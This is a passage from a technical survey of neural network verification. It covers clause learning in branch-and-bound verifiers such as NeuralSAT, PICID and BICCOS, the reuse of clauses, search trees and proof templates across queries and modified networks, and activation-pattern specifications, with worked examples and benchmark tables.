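If the solver in the enlarged example doesn't shorten its first clause, the clause has 11 literals and requires at least one of the ten extra units or the sum unit to be active. It can force a unit's state only when ten of these literals are false. That happens only directly next to the branch that produced the clause, where all ten extra units are inactive and the clause forces the sum unit to be active. Branch and bound would have opened that entry next anyway.

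The same is true in any search tree. Any two branches separate at a split where a unit is active in one and inactive in the other. If a clause lists every decision of a closed branch, every other branch already satisfies it at the unit where the two separated. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) start their method from this observation in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. A long clause can still help in a different tree, where the splits come in another order, but each additional literal halves the share of patterns it excludes. A clause with one literal excludes half of all conceivable patterns, and one with 11 literals excludes one in 2,048.

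### NeuralSAT and restarts

NeuralSAT shortens clauses mainly through the backward trace, which replaces propagated phases with the decisions that led to them. The trace does not reveal which decisions a relaxation needed, because the theory solver returns only "feasible" or "infeasible" and does not identify the phases its bound depended on.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 branches or 50 seconds, keeping the learned clauses. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 robustness queries for CIFAR-10 classifiers, after excluding any that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. With up to three restarts, NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 within half an hour each, compared with 38 without restarts. The median number of decisions fell by 9%.

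Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the effect of restarts, not of learning. Duong and colleagues argue that a restart without learned clauses would be little more than a new random seed, but they didn't test that version. In the later VeriStable experiments, adding restarts to a parallel search helped only slightly.

In the largest network tested, with 62,464 units, learned clauses had 16 literals on average. Duong and colleagues calculate that one such clause can block 2^62,448 assignments. This is only one in 65,536 of all possible assignments, and in the tree that produced the clause, many of the blocked assignments may belong to the branch the solver had just closed.

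Across five benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties, α,β-CROWN 452 and MN-BaB 367. All three use relaxations, but only NeuralSAT learns clauses. Its developers did not tune it for individual benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN's developers adjusted about ten parameters for each one.

### Farkas' lemma and PICID

Solving a linear program can identify which phases are needed for a contradiction. Farkas' lemma states that if a list of linear inequalities has no common solution, one can multiply them by suitable nonnegative numbers and add the results to get a false statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The multipliers are a certificate that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

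Take the branch of the two-unit example with the sum unit active and the difference unit inactive, and call the units' outputs zS and zD. A counterexample would need y = zS + zD to be at least 2.5. The certificate uses these inequalities:

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| zD ≤ 0 | difference unit inactive | 1 |
| zS ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | triangle of the sum unit | 1 |
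| x1 ≤ 1 | input set | 1/2 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | input set | 1/2 |
| zS ≤ x1 + x2 | sum unit active | 0 |

Adding the first four gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The sum unit's phase has multiplier 0, so the solver can leave it out of the clause. Another certificate uses zS ≤ x1 + x2 instead of the triangle, with a multiplier of 1 for each input limit. It also gives y ≤ 2, but a solver that returned it would keep both literals.

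Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, build clauses from such certificates. Their verifier, also named PICID, combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou as the theory solver. While searching, Marabou derives tighter bounds on individual variables, and each of these lemmas has a certificate of its own. When Marabou closes a branch, PICID works backwards:

1. List the bounds that the certificate uses with a nonzero coefficient.
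2. Ignore those that belong to the query itself. For each one that comes from a decision, add the opposite phase to the clause.
3. Among the bounds that come from lemmas, drop those that the contradiction does not need.
4. Apply the same steps to the certificates of the remaining lemmas.

The certificates already exist, so PICID does not have to solve the branch again with fewer phases. The table compares PICID with the version of Marabou that produces proofs. SafeNLP consists of small networks for language processing, and each MNIST query concerns a single wrong class.

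| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou: UNSAT / SAT | PICID: UNSAT / SAT | PICID on 16 cores: UNSAT / SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 87 / 40 | 95 / 42 | 110 / 45 |
| cersyve | 20 | 8 / 10 | 8 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 209 / 577 | 246 / 620 | 263 / 632 |
| MNIST | 540 | 165 / 35 | 209 / 25 | 215 / 54 |

On the UNSAT queries that all versions solved, PICID without parallel workers was 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as Marabou. Isac and colleagues report speedups by factors of 2.3 to 5 over a slower version of Marabou that writes its proofs in the same format as PICID. Clause learning may not explain the whole gain, because PICID also adds a rule from SAT solving to the way Marabou chooses splits.

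PICID writes its UNSAT proofs in Alethe, a standard format, and the independent checker Carcara verifies them with exact arithmetic. Of the 504 proofs that PICID produced without parallel workers, 500 were valid, two had gaps and two were invalid. Three of the four faulty proofs were for cersyve queries, where rounding errors are a problem. On one cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou found a counterexample, and the proof had a gap at the doubtful step. Another 54 UNSAT answers have no proof because preprocessing had already settled the queries.

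NeuralSAT proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties, far more than PICID. NeuralSAT's relaxations are harder to turn into detailed proofs, and checking confirmed only 58 of its answers, compared with 94 for PICID. NeuralSAT can also split inputs on small networks like these, so the comparison does not show which verifier has the better clauses.

### Turning clauses into cutting planes

A SAT solver can use a clause only once all of its literals but one are false. Zhou and colleagues convert clauses into linear inequalities, which can tighten the relaxation even before the verifier has split any of the units involved. Such an inequality is a cutting plane, or cut, which removes points that the relaxation allows but that correspond to no counterexample.

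The conversion uses the 0-1 variables of the MILP formulation, where 1 stands for active. For a closed branch, add the variables of the units it fixed as active and subtract those of the units it fixed as inactive. The result must be at most the number of units fixed as active, minus 1. In the two-unit example, let a be the variable of the sum unit and b that of the difference unit. Closing the branch with the first active and the second inactive gives

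a − b ≤ 0

Dropping the sum unit's phase gives the stronger cut b ≥ 1. The longer cut does not improve the first relaxation, because at the input (1, 0), a and b can both be 0.75, which satisfies the cut and still allows y = 3. Together, the short cuts a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 lower the bound to 2 and prove the property without branching.

The method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. It shortens cuts by trial:

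1. Score each phase of a closed branch by how much the bound improved when the search fixed it.
2. Keep every phase whose multiplier in the bound is above zero. These are the β multipliers of bound propagation, which play the same role as the multipliers in a Farkas certificate.
3. Drop the low-scoring half of the phases, except for those kept in step 2.
4. Compute the bound again. If it still proves the property, add the shorter cut to all open entries.

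Step 4 needs a new bound because fixing a phase also removes the unit's triangle. Dropping the phase brings the triangle back, which can loosen the bound even if the multiplier is zero. BICCOS also searches breadth-first, since branches closed near the root have fewer phases to begin with. Before the main search, it can explore several shallow trees with different splits, because a cut from one tree may prune another.

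Shortening adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries, and the shallow trees add 2 to 10 seconds. Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with α,β-CROWN without cuts and with an older version that takes its cuts from a MILP solver. All three used the same splitting rule. The last column gives the highest number that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | No cuts | MILP cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
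|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (images) | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |

On the large networks of the 2024 benchmarks, the MILP solver produced no cuts before time ran out, while BICCOS produced more than 100 per hard query. BICCOS can also use MILP cuts, and on oval22 most of the gain comes from them. Without them, BICCOS verified 22 queries.

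The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the share of images proved robust rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. Little of this gain seems to come from the shallow trees, although Zhou and colleagues credit them with much of it. In their measurements, shortened cuts alone reached 52.0%, and adding the trees raised this only to 52.5%. Across all ten test sets, the trees changed the result by between −3.3 and +0.5 percentage points.

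### Lemmas from probing

NeuralSAT, PICID and BICCOS learn clauses only from branches that have failed. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a method that looks for clauses before the search starts. Like iterative propagation, it assumes each phase of each unstable unit in turn and keeps the opposite phase as a lemma if no counterexample can have the assumed phase. It differs in using only a quick bound computation and in also recording an implication whenever the assumption forces another unit into one phase.

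In the two-unit example, assuming that either unit is inactive gives a bound of 2, so probing finds both one-literal clauses at once. In Swisa and Katz's example network, the first unit being inactive implies that the second is too.

The implications then shorten the clauses that PICID or BICCOS finds. If a closed branch has both of those units inactive, the second phase follows from the first, so the clause can omit it. If two phases in the branch imply opposite phases for another unit, they contradict each other, and the clause shrinks to two literals, however long it was. When the implications don't help, the method fixes the phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, until a quick bound computation rules out the combination.

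Probing also tightens bounds directly. Every input puts the probed unit in one of its two phases, so any other unit's pre-activation must lie in one of the two ranges computed for those phases. The smallest interval that covers both ranges can be narrower than the original range.

The table shows the effect on Marabou with PICID, running on CPUs, and on α,β-CROWN with BICCOS, running on a GPU. Entries and times are averages over the UNSAT queries that each version solved.

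| Verifier and benchmark | UNSAT solved, before → after | Entries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 1,724 → 795 | 142.2 → 75.6 s |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 16 → 13 | 12.8 → 37.7 s |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 42.5 → 25.9 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 → 4.3 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 → 10.1 s |
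| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 s |

Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP, which Davis and Wu attribute to the changed search order. Probing took 19% of its total time on MNIST and less than 3% on the other two benchmarks.

Better clauses may account for only part of Marabou's gain. Shortening succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, but on ACAS Xu the method attempted it on only 27 of 147 queries, while the intervals from probing tightened more than 700 bounds per query. Davis and Wu count how often each component succeeds, but not how many queries it solves on its own.

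### When bounds are cheap

Learning saves bound computations, so its value depends on how long each one takes. In Marabou, time falls almost in proportion to the number of entries. On ACAS Xu, lookahead lemmas cut the entries by 54% and the time by 47%. In α,β-CROWN, they cut the entries on CNN-B-Adv by 71% but the time by only 10%. Probing took about four seconds per query there, which explains part of the gap. Batching on the GPU probably explains much of the rest, since the GPU bounds many entries at once and a smaller batch takes nearly as long as a full one.

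In BICCOS, shortening a clause requires computing at least one extra bound, and the clause has to close enough other entries to make up for that work. Zhou and colleagues limit this extra work by shortening only once per branch and only in the first 40 rounds of the search, when clauses are still short.

Comparing BICCOS with α,β-CROWN without cuts is the best available test of learning on a GPU, because both use the same hardware and splitting rule. BICCOS proved six more properties on CIFAR-100 and five more on TinyImageNet, out of 200 queries each. These gains are much smaller than those from PICID and lookahead lemmas in Marabou, where each bound takes longer to compute.

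## Can ruled-out patterns be reused for another query or another network?

Verifiers normally discard their conflict clauses at the end of a query, although people rarely run only one query on a network. An engineer runs one query for each noise level to find out how much noise an image classifier tolerates. A developer has to verify a network again after compressing it to fit on a small device. The old clauses remain correct if the new query concerns the same network and is narrower than the old one. If the weights have changed, the clauses may be wrong, but a verifier can still reuse other parts of the earlier search.

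### Refinement

Elsaleh and colleagues call a query a refinement of an earlier one if both concern the same network and the new query's input set and forbidden set lie inside those of the earlier query. They prove that every conflict clause of the earlier query also holds for the refinement.

Suppose a clause from the earlier query rules out a combination of phases, but the refinement has a counterexample x with those phases. Then x is also in the earlier query's input set, and its output is in that query's forbidden set. The network is the same, so x produces the same phases in both queries. So x is a counterexample to the earlier query with phases that the clause correctly ruled out, which is a contradiction.

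In the two-unit example, suppose a verifier is working on y ≤ 2.5 over the full square. It has learned that any counterexample must activate both units, but it runs out of time before computing the last bound. The next query has the same property on a smaller box, with x1 and x2 between −0.9 and 0.9. Both pre-activations now lie between −1.8 and 1.8, so the triangles give

y ≤ x1 + 1.8 ≤ 2.7

This is too loose, so a verifier without the clauses would have to split both units. The two inherited clauses fix both units as active, so the output is 2·x1, which is at most 1.8. The proof then needs no split.

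If the verifier proves a query UNSAT, it can skip any refinement of that query, because the refinement is also UNSAT. Clauses inherited from the earlier query therefore help only when that query timed out or ended with a counterexample.

Reusing the clauses on a larger box would be unsound. If both inputs range from −1.5 to 1.5, the input (1.4, −1.5) gives y = 2.9 with the sum unit inactive, so the clause "the sum unit is active" would exclude this counterexample. The verifier could still answer correctly, because (1.5, 0) is a counterexample with both units active. But if we widen only the range of x2, to between −2 and 2, the verifier wrongly returns UNSAT. The clauses force y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, and so exclude the counterexample (1, −2), where y = 3.

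### Searching with inherited clauses

Elsaleh and colleagues added clause reuse to Marabou, with CaDiCaL as the SAT solver. For each query, the verifier does the following:

1. Load the clauses from the earlier queries that this one refines into a new SAT solver.
2. Take an entry and compute its bounds as usual. If they rule out a counterexample, record the entry's phases as a new clause and go to the next entry.
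3. If the bounds are too loose, pass the phases fixed so far to the SAT solver.
4. If these phases contradict the clauses, discard the entry. If the clauses force further phases, fix those too.
5. Split the entry if it is still open.

Because the method doesn't shorten its clauses, each one prunes almost nothing in the tree that produced it, but together they can be useful in a later query. If the earlier search closed every leaf below an entry, those leaves' clauses together rule out the entry. When the new search reaches an entry with the same phases, the SAT solver can close it immediately. If the entry had 500 leaves below it, this replaces up to 999 bound computations with one.

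### Inheriting clauses in a binary search

The robustness radius of an image is the largest distance within which no change to its pixels alters the classifier's answer. A program can find it by binary search, repeatedly testing a radius between one known to be safe and one known to be unsafe. If the result is UNSAT, no counterexample exists within the tested radius, which becomes the new safe limit. If the result is SAT, the solver has found a counterexample, and its distance from the image, which may be smaller than the tested radius, becomes the new unsafe limit.

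The radius goes up and down during this search, and each query can reuse clauses only from earlier queries with a larger radius. Suppose the query at 0.04 returns SAT, the query at 0.02 returns UNSAT, and the program tries 0.03 next. The new box lies inside the 0.04 box, so the clauses from that query still hold. The clauses from 0.02 were proved only for inputs within 0.02 of the image. Any counterexample to the new query must lie outside that smaller box, so it may have phases that those clauses rule out.

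A query that times out can also supply clauses. When the query for a radius in the middle of the interval times out, the program tries a smaller radius and reuses the clauses for everything the unfinished search ruled out.

### Three experiments

Elsaleh and colleagues tested clause reuse on three tasks. In the first, they looked for the robustness radius of each of 1,000 handwritten digits to within 0.001, using a classifier with two layers of 256 units.

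The second task used input splitting to verify a Lyapunov function for a spacecraft docking controller with four state variables. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the system approaches its goal, which helps prove that the spacecraft arrives safely. The verifier first tries a query for five seconds. If the query times out, the verifier halves the widest input range and gives each half 1.5 times as long. Each half inherits clauses from the queries it was cut from, but not from the other half, because neither half contains the other. Training the function had produced 680 queries, of which 491 needed splitting.

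The third task was to explain why a classifier recognised a traffic sign, by finding a small set of pixels that fixes the answer whatever the other pixels show. The program starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free a group of them. If the answer could change or the query times out, it tries to free only part of the group. Fewer pixels can then vary, so the new query is a refinement and inherits the clauses. If the program frees the group, it moves on to different pixels, and the next query is not a refinement. Of 1,000 images, 70 produced clauses that a later query could inherit, and the results cover only those 70.

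The last column of the table counts how often inherited clauses closed an entry or fixed a phase.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded per task | Effects per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s, 160 of 1,000 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Lyapunov function | 84.1 s, 489 of 491 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanation | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

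Reuse made the explanations only 0.5% smaller. It mainly helped the program reach small explanations sooner, but this benefit appeared only after about 20 seconds. Before that, recording clauses sometimes slowed the program slightly.

The largest speed-up, 1.92 times on the Lyapunov queries, came with fewer than two effects per task. One early effect can remove a large part of the search. It can also let a query finish just before its time limit, which avoids a split and two further queries. Part of the gain may also come from the new version of Marabou's ability to keep the encoded network in memory between queries. Elsaleh and colleagues don't say whether the baseline did this too.

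### Why clauses fail when the weights change

The proof of clause reuse requires the two queries to concern the same network. Suppose a developer changes the output weight of the difference unit from 1 to 1.4, so that

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1.4·ReLU(x1 − x2)

The input (0.9, −1) leaves the sum unit inactive and gives y = 2.66, so the clause "the sum unit is active" no longer holds for the property y ≤ 2.5. With a weight of 1.1 it would still hold, because the difference unit alone could contribute at most 2.2, but the verifier would have to compute a new bound to prove this.

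Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore reuse the splits of the earlier search and recompute the bounds. Their tool, IVAN, requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture. It works as follows:

1. Verify the original network and save the search tree, including the bound of every entry.
2. Measure how much each split improved the bound in each half, and take the smaller improvement as the split's score.
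3. Remove splits with a score below a threshold θ. Replace each one with the subtree of the half whose bound changed less, and discard the other subtree.
4. Compute a new bound for every leaf of the remaining tree, using the changed network.
5. If a leaf's bound is too loose, split it further. Choose the unit with the highest value of α·(usual score) + (1 − α)·(average observed score − θ), where α is between 0 and 1.

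The leaves of such a tree cover every activation pattern, whatever the weights are. Since IVAN proves each leaf again, a poorly chosen tree can make it slow but not unsound.

In the two-unit example, the saved tree for y ≤ 2.5 has three leaves. When the output weight changes to 1.1, the new upper bounds on y are 2.2 with the sum unit inactive, 2 with only the sum unit active, and 2.2 with both active. All three are below 2.5, so IVAN proves the property by computing three bounds, while a search from scratch computes five. Reusing an unpruned tree avoids just under half the bound computations if a new search would have made the same splits, because IVAN skips every entry above the leaves.

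Pruning the saved tree can reduce the work further. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, verifying a small network with four ReLUs takes nine bounds from scratch, five with the saved tree and three after pruning it. But pruning can also remove a split that the new proof needs. In the two-unit example, splitting the sum unit did not improve the bound in the active half, so the split's score is 0 and IVAN would remove it. The pruned tree splits only the difference unit. With that unit active, the new bound is 3.2, and IVAN has to split the sum unit again. It computes four bounds in total, compared with three with the unpruned tree.

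### How much change IVAN can handle

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on quantised networks, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory and time. They rounded the weights to 16-bit and 8-bit integers. In a separate stress test, they changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows IVAN's speedup over verifying the changed network from scratch. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

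| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Larger changes to the network generally reduce the benefit, and at 10% IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks. The old splits no longer suit the new network, but IVAN still has to bound all the leaves they produce.

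On the quantised networks, reusing the full tree without pruning gave speed-ups between 0.75 and 2.51, while starting from scratch with the improved split order gave speed-ups between 1.13 and 2.71. The complete method was faster than both in nine of the ten cases. The abstract reports a geometric mean speed-up of 2.4, but the geometric mean of the ten values in the table is 2.2.

The gains come mainly from hard queries. In the best case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73 because pruning had reduced the tree from 345 entries to 28. Queries that took more than ten seconds from scratch had an average speed-up of 3.1 times. IVAN also works with input splits, since a saved tree can contain those instead of phases. On ACAS Xu, it was 9.5 times as fast after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding.

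For the image classifiers, the baseline solves a linear program for every entry, so the gains would probably be smaller in a GPU verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which the experiments do not include. Ugare and colleagues tried the warm-start option of a commercial MILP solver, which starts from an earlier solution, but it made little difference.

They also prove that the old tree is still sufficient if the output weights change by no more than a certain amount, measured as the length of the vector of changes. This amount is the smallest gap between a leaf's bound and the property's limit, divided by the greatest length of the last hidden layer's output vector in any leaf. If the weights change by more than this, the tree may need more splits.

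In the two-unit example, every leaf has a bound of 2, so the gap to 2.5 is 0.5. The hidden outputs have length at most 2, so the limit is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This limit is exact here because raising the difference unit's weight from 1 to 1.25 makes the largest output 2.5, and any further increase violates the property. The theorem covers changes to the last layer only, whereas quantisation changes every layer.

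### Do small weight changes preserve activation patterns?

If a small weight change left most activation patterns intact, old splits might remain useful. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves a limited version of this stability, namely that for almost all weights and almost all inputs, a sufficiently small weight change preserves that input's activation pattern.

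The proof uses the fact that each pre-activation depends continuously on the weights, so a nonzero pre-activation keeps its sign if the weights change by a small enough amount. Each unit has its own limit on this change, and the smallest limit works for the whole network. The argument does not cover inputs exactly on a boundary or special weights that make a pre-activation zero on a whole region.

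A verifier would need a single limit on weight changes that holds for every input in a query, and the theorem doesn't provide one. In the two-unit example, the difference unit has pre-activation 0.05 at (0.3, 0.25). Changing its weight on x2 from −1 to −1.1 lowers this to 0.025, so the unit stays active. At (0.301, 0.3), which is closer to the boundary, changing the weight to only −1.01 makes the unit inactive. The allowed change shrinks to zero near the boundary, so no single limit works for an input set that crosses it.

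An old clause can become false even if every input keeps its activation pattern. For example, changing the difference unit's output weight to 1.4 affects neither pre-activation, so the patterns and their regions stay the same. But it changes the affine functions on those regions, which makes the clause "the sum unit is active" false.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues also measured how patterns and weights change during training. After every batch, they recorded the average weight change and the share of units that changed phase on a fixed set of validation inputs. They scaled both curves to a common range and took the ratio of their averages. A ratio above 1 means pattern changes died down earlier than weight changes.

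The median ratio over 18 combinations of network and dataset was 2.7. The mean was higher, at 3.85, because a few transformers had large ratios, including GPT-2 at 12. Three of the four plain fully connected networks had ratios between 1.05 and 1.23. The fourth, a digit classifier, had a ratio of 0.71, so its patterns settled later than its weights. The evidence that patterns settle early is weakest for fully connected digit classifiers, which are common verification benchmarks.

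The scaling also removes the absolute size of the changes, so the ratios do not show how many units would switch phase after a given weight change. Quantisation changes all weights at once, which may affect patterns differently from a small training step. A direct test would compare the original and quantised networks on two things: their patterns on the inputs of a verification query, and the search trees that the verifier builds for them.

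### Reusing bounds instead of phases

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reuse bounds between queries on the same network, even when neither input set contains the other. The method stores a template, which is a box of values at one hidden layer that the verifier has already proved lead only to allowed outputs. For a new query, the verifier propagates bounds to that layer. If the resulting bounds lie inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

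In the two-unit example, a template can allow each hidden unit's output to range from 0 to 1.25, which guarantees y ≤ 2.5. On the box with x1 between −1 and 0.25 and x2 between −1 and 1, both pre-activations are at most 1.25, so the template proves the property there. It also proves the property on the box with x1 between 0 and 0.75 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither box contains the other, so neither query refines the other.

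Fischer and colleagues applied this to attacks that replace a small square of an image. A 28-by-28-pixel digit image has 729 positions for a two-by-two square, and each needs its own proof. To build a template for an image, the method finds the largest uniform pixel change for which it can prove the classification. It then turns the bounds at a chosen layer into a box and scales the box as far as the proof allows.

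On a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 units, 94.1% of the positions matched a template, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 seconds to 1.11. Using four templates instead of one increased the matches to 95.0%, but the time needed to build and check them raised the average to 3.49 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same size, only 33.7% of the positions matched. Across the classifiers tested, the speed-up was between 1.2 and 2 for these attacks, and between 1.6 and 2.9 for small rotations combined with changes in brightness and contrast.

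The choice of layer matters because an early match saves more work but is less likely. If every layer takes equally long and templates cost nothing, a match rate ρ at layer k of L gives a speed-up of

1 / (1 − ρ·(L − k)/L)

With a template at the second of seven layers, a match rate of 94% speeds up verification by a factor of at most 3.0, and a match rate of 34% by at most 1.3. The time spent building and checking templates reduces these speed-ups and can make verification slower than it would be without templates.

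Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain low match rates through ReLU phases. A template that covers a query has wider pre-activation ranges, so every unit that is unstable in the query must also be unstable in the template. A template for many queries must therefore include all their unstable units. If 100 queries each have five unstable units and no two queries share one, the template has at least 500 unstable units and is probably too loose to prove anything.

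Das and colleagues measure what share of units are stable across a group of queries. If the share is low, templates are unlikely to save time. Their tool, FastCert, samples a few queries, predicts how many queries will match a template, and then either chooses the layers for the templates or uses no templates. For attacks that change a few arbitrary pixels, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

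FANC (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) transfers templates from one network to approximate versions of it. A template at layer k depends only on the layers after k, so the verifier must prove it again only if those layers have changed. One proof can then serve many queries. Ugare and colleagues explain that FANC supports only certain kinds of input change and works with incomplete verifiers. Templates therefore speed up proofs that use bound propagation, while clauses and saved trees help when a verifier has to branch.

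### Other ways to handle a changed network

ReluDiff, introduced in 2020, bounds how far the outputs of two similar networks can differ. In the two-unit example, raising the difference unit's output weight from 1 to 1.1 adds at most 0.2 to the output. The original network's output never exceeds 2, so the new network's output never exceeds 2.2, and y ≤ 2.5 still holds. This approach reuses the result proved for the original network rather than the search that proved it. Ugare and colleagues suggest combining it with IVAN when several modified networks need the same check.

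Elsaleh and colleagues list three other incremental methods for networks that change between queries. Residual reasoning (2022) first verifies a simplified network, then reuses information from that step after making the network more detailed. I-IVAN (2024) reuses successful phase splits, as IVAN does. A 2025 method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues uses the potential for counterexamples to guide the search. None of the three carries conflict clauses between queries on one fixed network.

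A project at POSTECH, a South Korean university, aims to store implications between phases in a database and reuse them in later verification runs. POSTECH's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* calls such an implication an "activation property". For example, if one unit is active and another inactive, a third cannot be active. The verifier would extract these implications from branches without counterexamples, generalise them and load the ones that apply to a new run. The project aims to reuse implications across similar networks, so it has to determine which ones remain valid after the weights change. As of October 2025, the researchers were still working on an efficient way to generalise the implications and had published no measurements.

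## Can an activation pattern itself define the inputs to be verified?

So far, the input set of every query has come from outside the network, such as a controller's state space or a box around an image. The boxes around images contain very few other real images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MNIST. One test image of the digit 1 differs from the closest training image by 0.53 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8. So no verifier can prove the network robust on a box around the training image that is large enough to contain the test image.

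Geng and colleagues propose describing the input set by a partial activation pattern instead. Two images of the same digit can have very different pixels and still put most units in the same phases. If a verifier proves that the network classifies every input that produces these phases as a 1, the proof also covers new images that produce them.

### From training images to a query

The selection rule uses the training images of one class and a threshold δ above 0.5:

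1. Run the network on each image and count how often each hidden unit is active.
2. Fix a unit as active if it is active on at least a share δ of the images.
3. Fix it as inactive if it is active on at most a share 1 − δ.
4. Leave all other units open.

We call 1 − δ the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, the rule fixes every unit that has the same phase on at least 99% of the images.

An input follows a pattern P if it puts every fixed unit in the chosen phase. Let F_i(x) be the network's score for class i. The property for class i is then

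for every x that follows P and every class j ≠ i: F_i(x) > F_j(x)

A second version also requires every pixel of x to lie within ε of the corresponding pixel in a reference image. Both versions work in existing verifiers. In Marabou, Geng and colleagues replace each fixed unit's ReLU constraint with the linear constraints of its phase.

A made-up classifier with the three units from earlier sections shows the whole procedure. Its inputs lie in the square, and it raises an alarm if the score

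y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

is above 0.9. Suppose the training set has ten inputs that people have labelled "alarm".

| Training inputs | Sum unit | Difference unit | Third unit | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight inputs like (0.8, 0.1) | active | active | active | alarm |
| (0.6, 0.8) | active | inactive | active | alarm |
| (0.2, 0.1) | active | active | inactive | no alarm (wrong) |

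With zero tolerance, the rule fixes only the sum unit, which is active on all ten training inputs. The query is SAT, because (0.2, 0.1) follows this pattern and has a score of 0.4. With a tolerance of 10%, the rule fixes all three units as active. The score is then 3·x1 − 0.5, and x1 is at least 0.5, so the score is at least 1 and the query is UNSAT. Each fixed unit excludes at most one training input, but together the three exclude two, so the pattern covers the other eight.

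### Fewer splits, but a larger input set

The verifier no longer has to split any phase that the pattern fixes. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a pattern for the digit 1 that fixes 745 of the 1,024 units in a classifier with four layers of 256, leaving 279 open.

However, the input set may be much larger than a small box around one image. Without a distance bound, every pixel can range from 0 to 1, which makes the pre-activation bounds loose and leaves few of the units that the pattern leaves open stable. In a small box, many units are already stable, so fixing them saves no splits. A pattern query can therefore be easier or harder than an ordinary robustness query.

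### Patterns used alone

Geng and colleagues first counted how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the patterns they learned from the training images. The table shows their counts summed over all ten digits.

| Tolerance | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 1% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 5% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 10% | 778 | 0 |

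A higher tolerance fixes more units, so the pattern covers fewer images. The tolerance applies to each unit separately, so a tolerance of 1% can exclude much more than 1% of the images.

They then ran Marabou on the training image of a 1 from the opening example, with a limit of ten minutes per query. Each of the nine wrong digits needs its own query.

| Input set | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
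|---|---|---|---|
| changes up to 0.2, no pattern | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| changes up to 0.2, pattern with 0% tolerance | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| changes up to 0.2, pattern with 1% tolerance | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| all images, pattern with 1% tolerance | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The main result is in the last row, which uses the pattern alone. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow that pattern. Geng and colleagues write that no earlier MNIST specification had covered a substantial share of the test images.

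They report this result only for the digit 1. It cannot hold for every digit, because in another experiment they found an input near an image of a 9 that follows the 9 pattern with 1% tolerance, yet the network does not classify it as a 9. That input is also a counterexample when the pattern alone defines the inputs to be verified.

### Patterns combined with a distance bound

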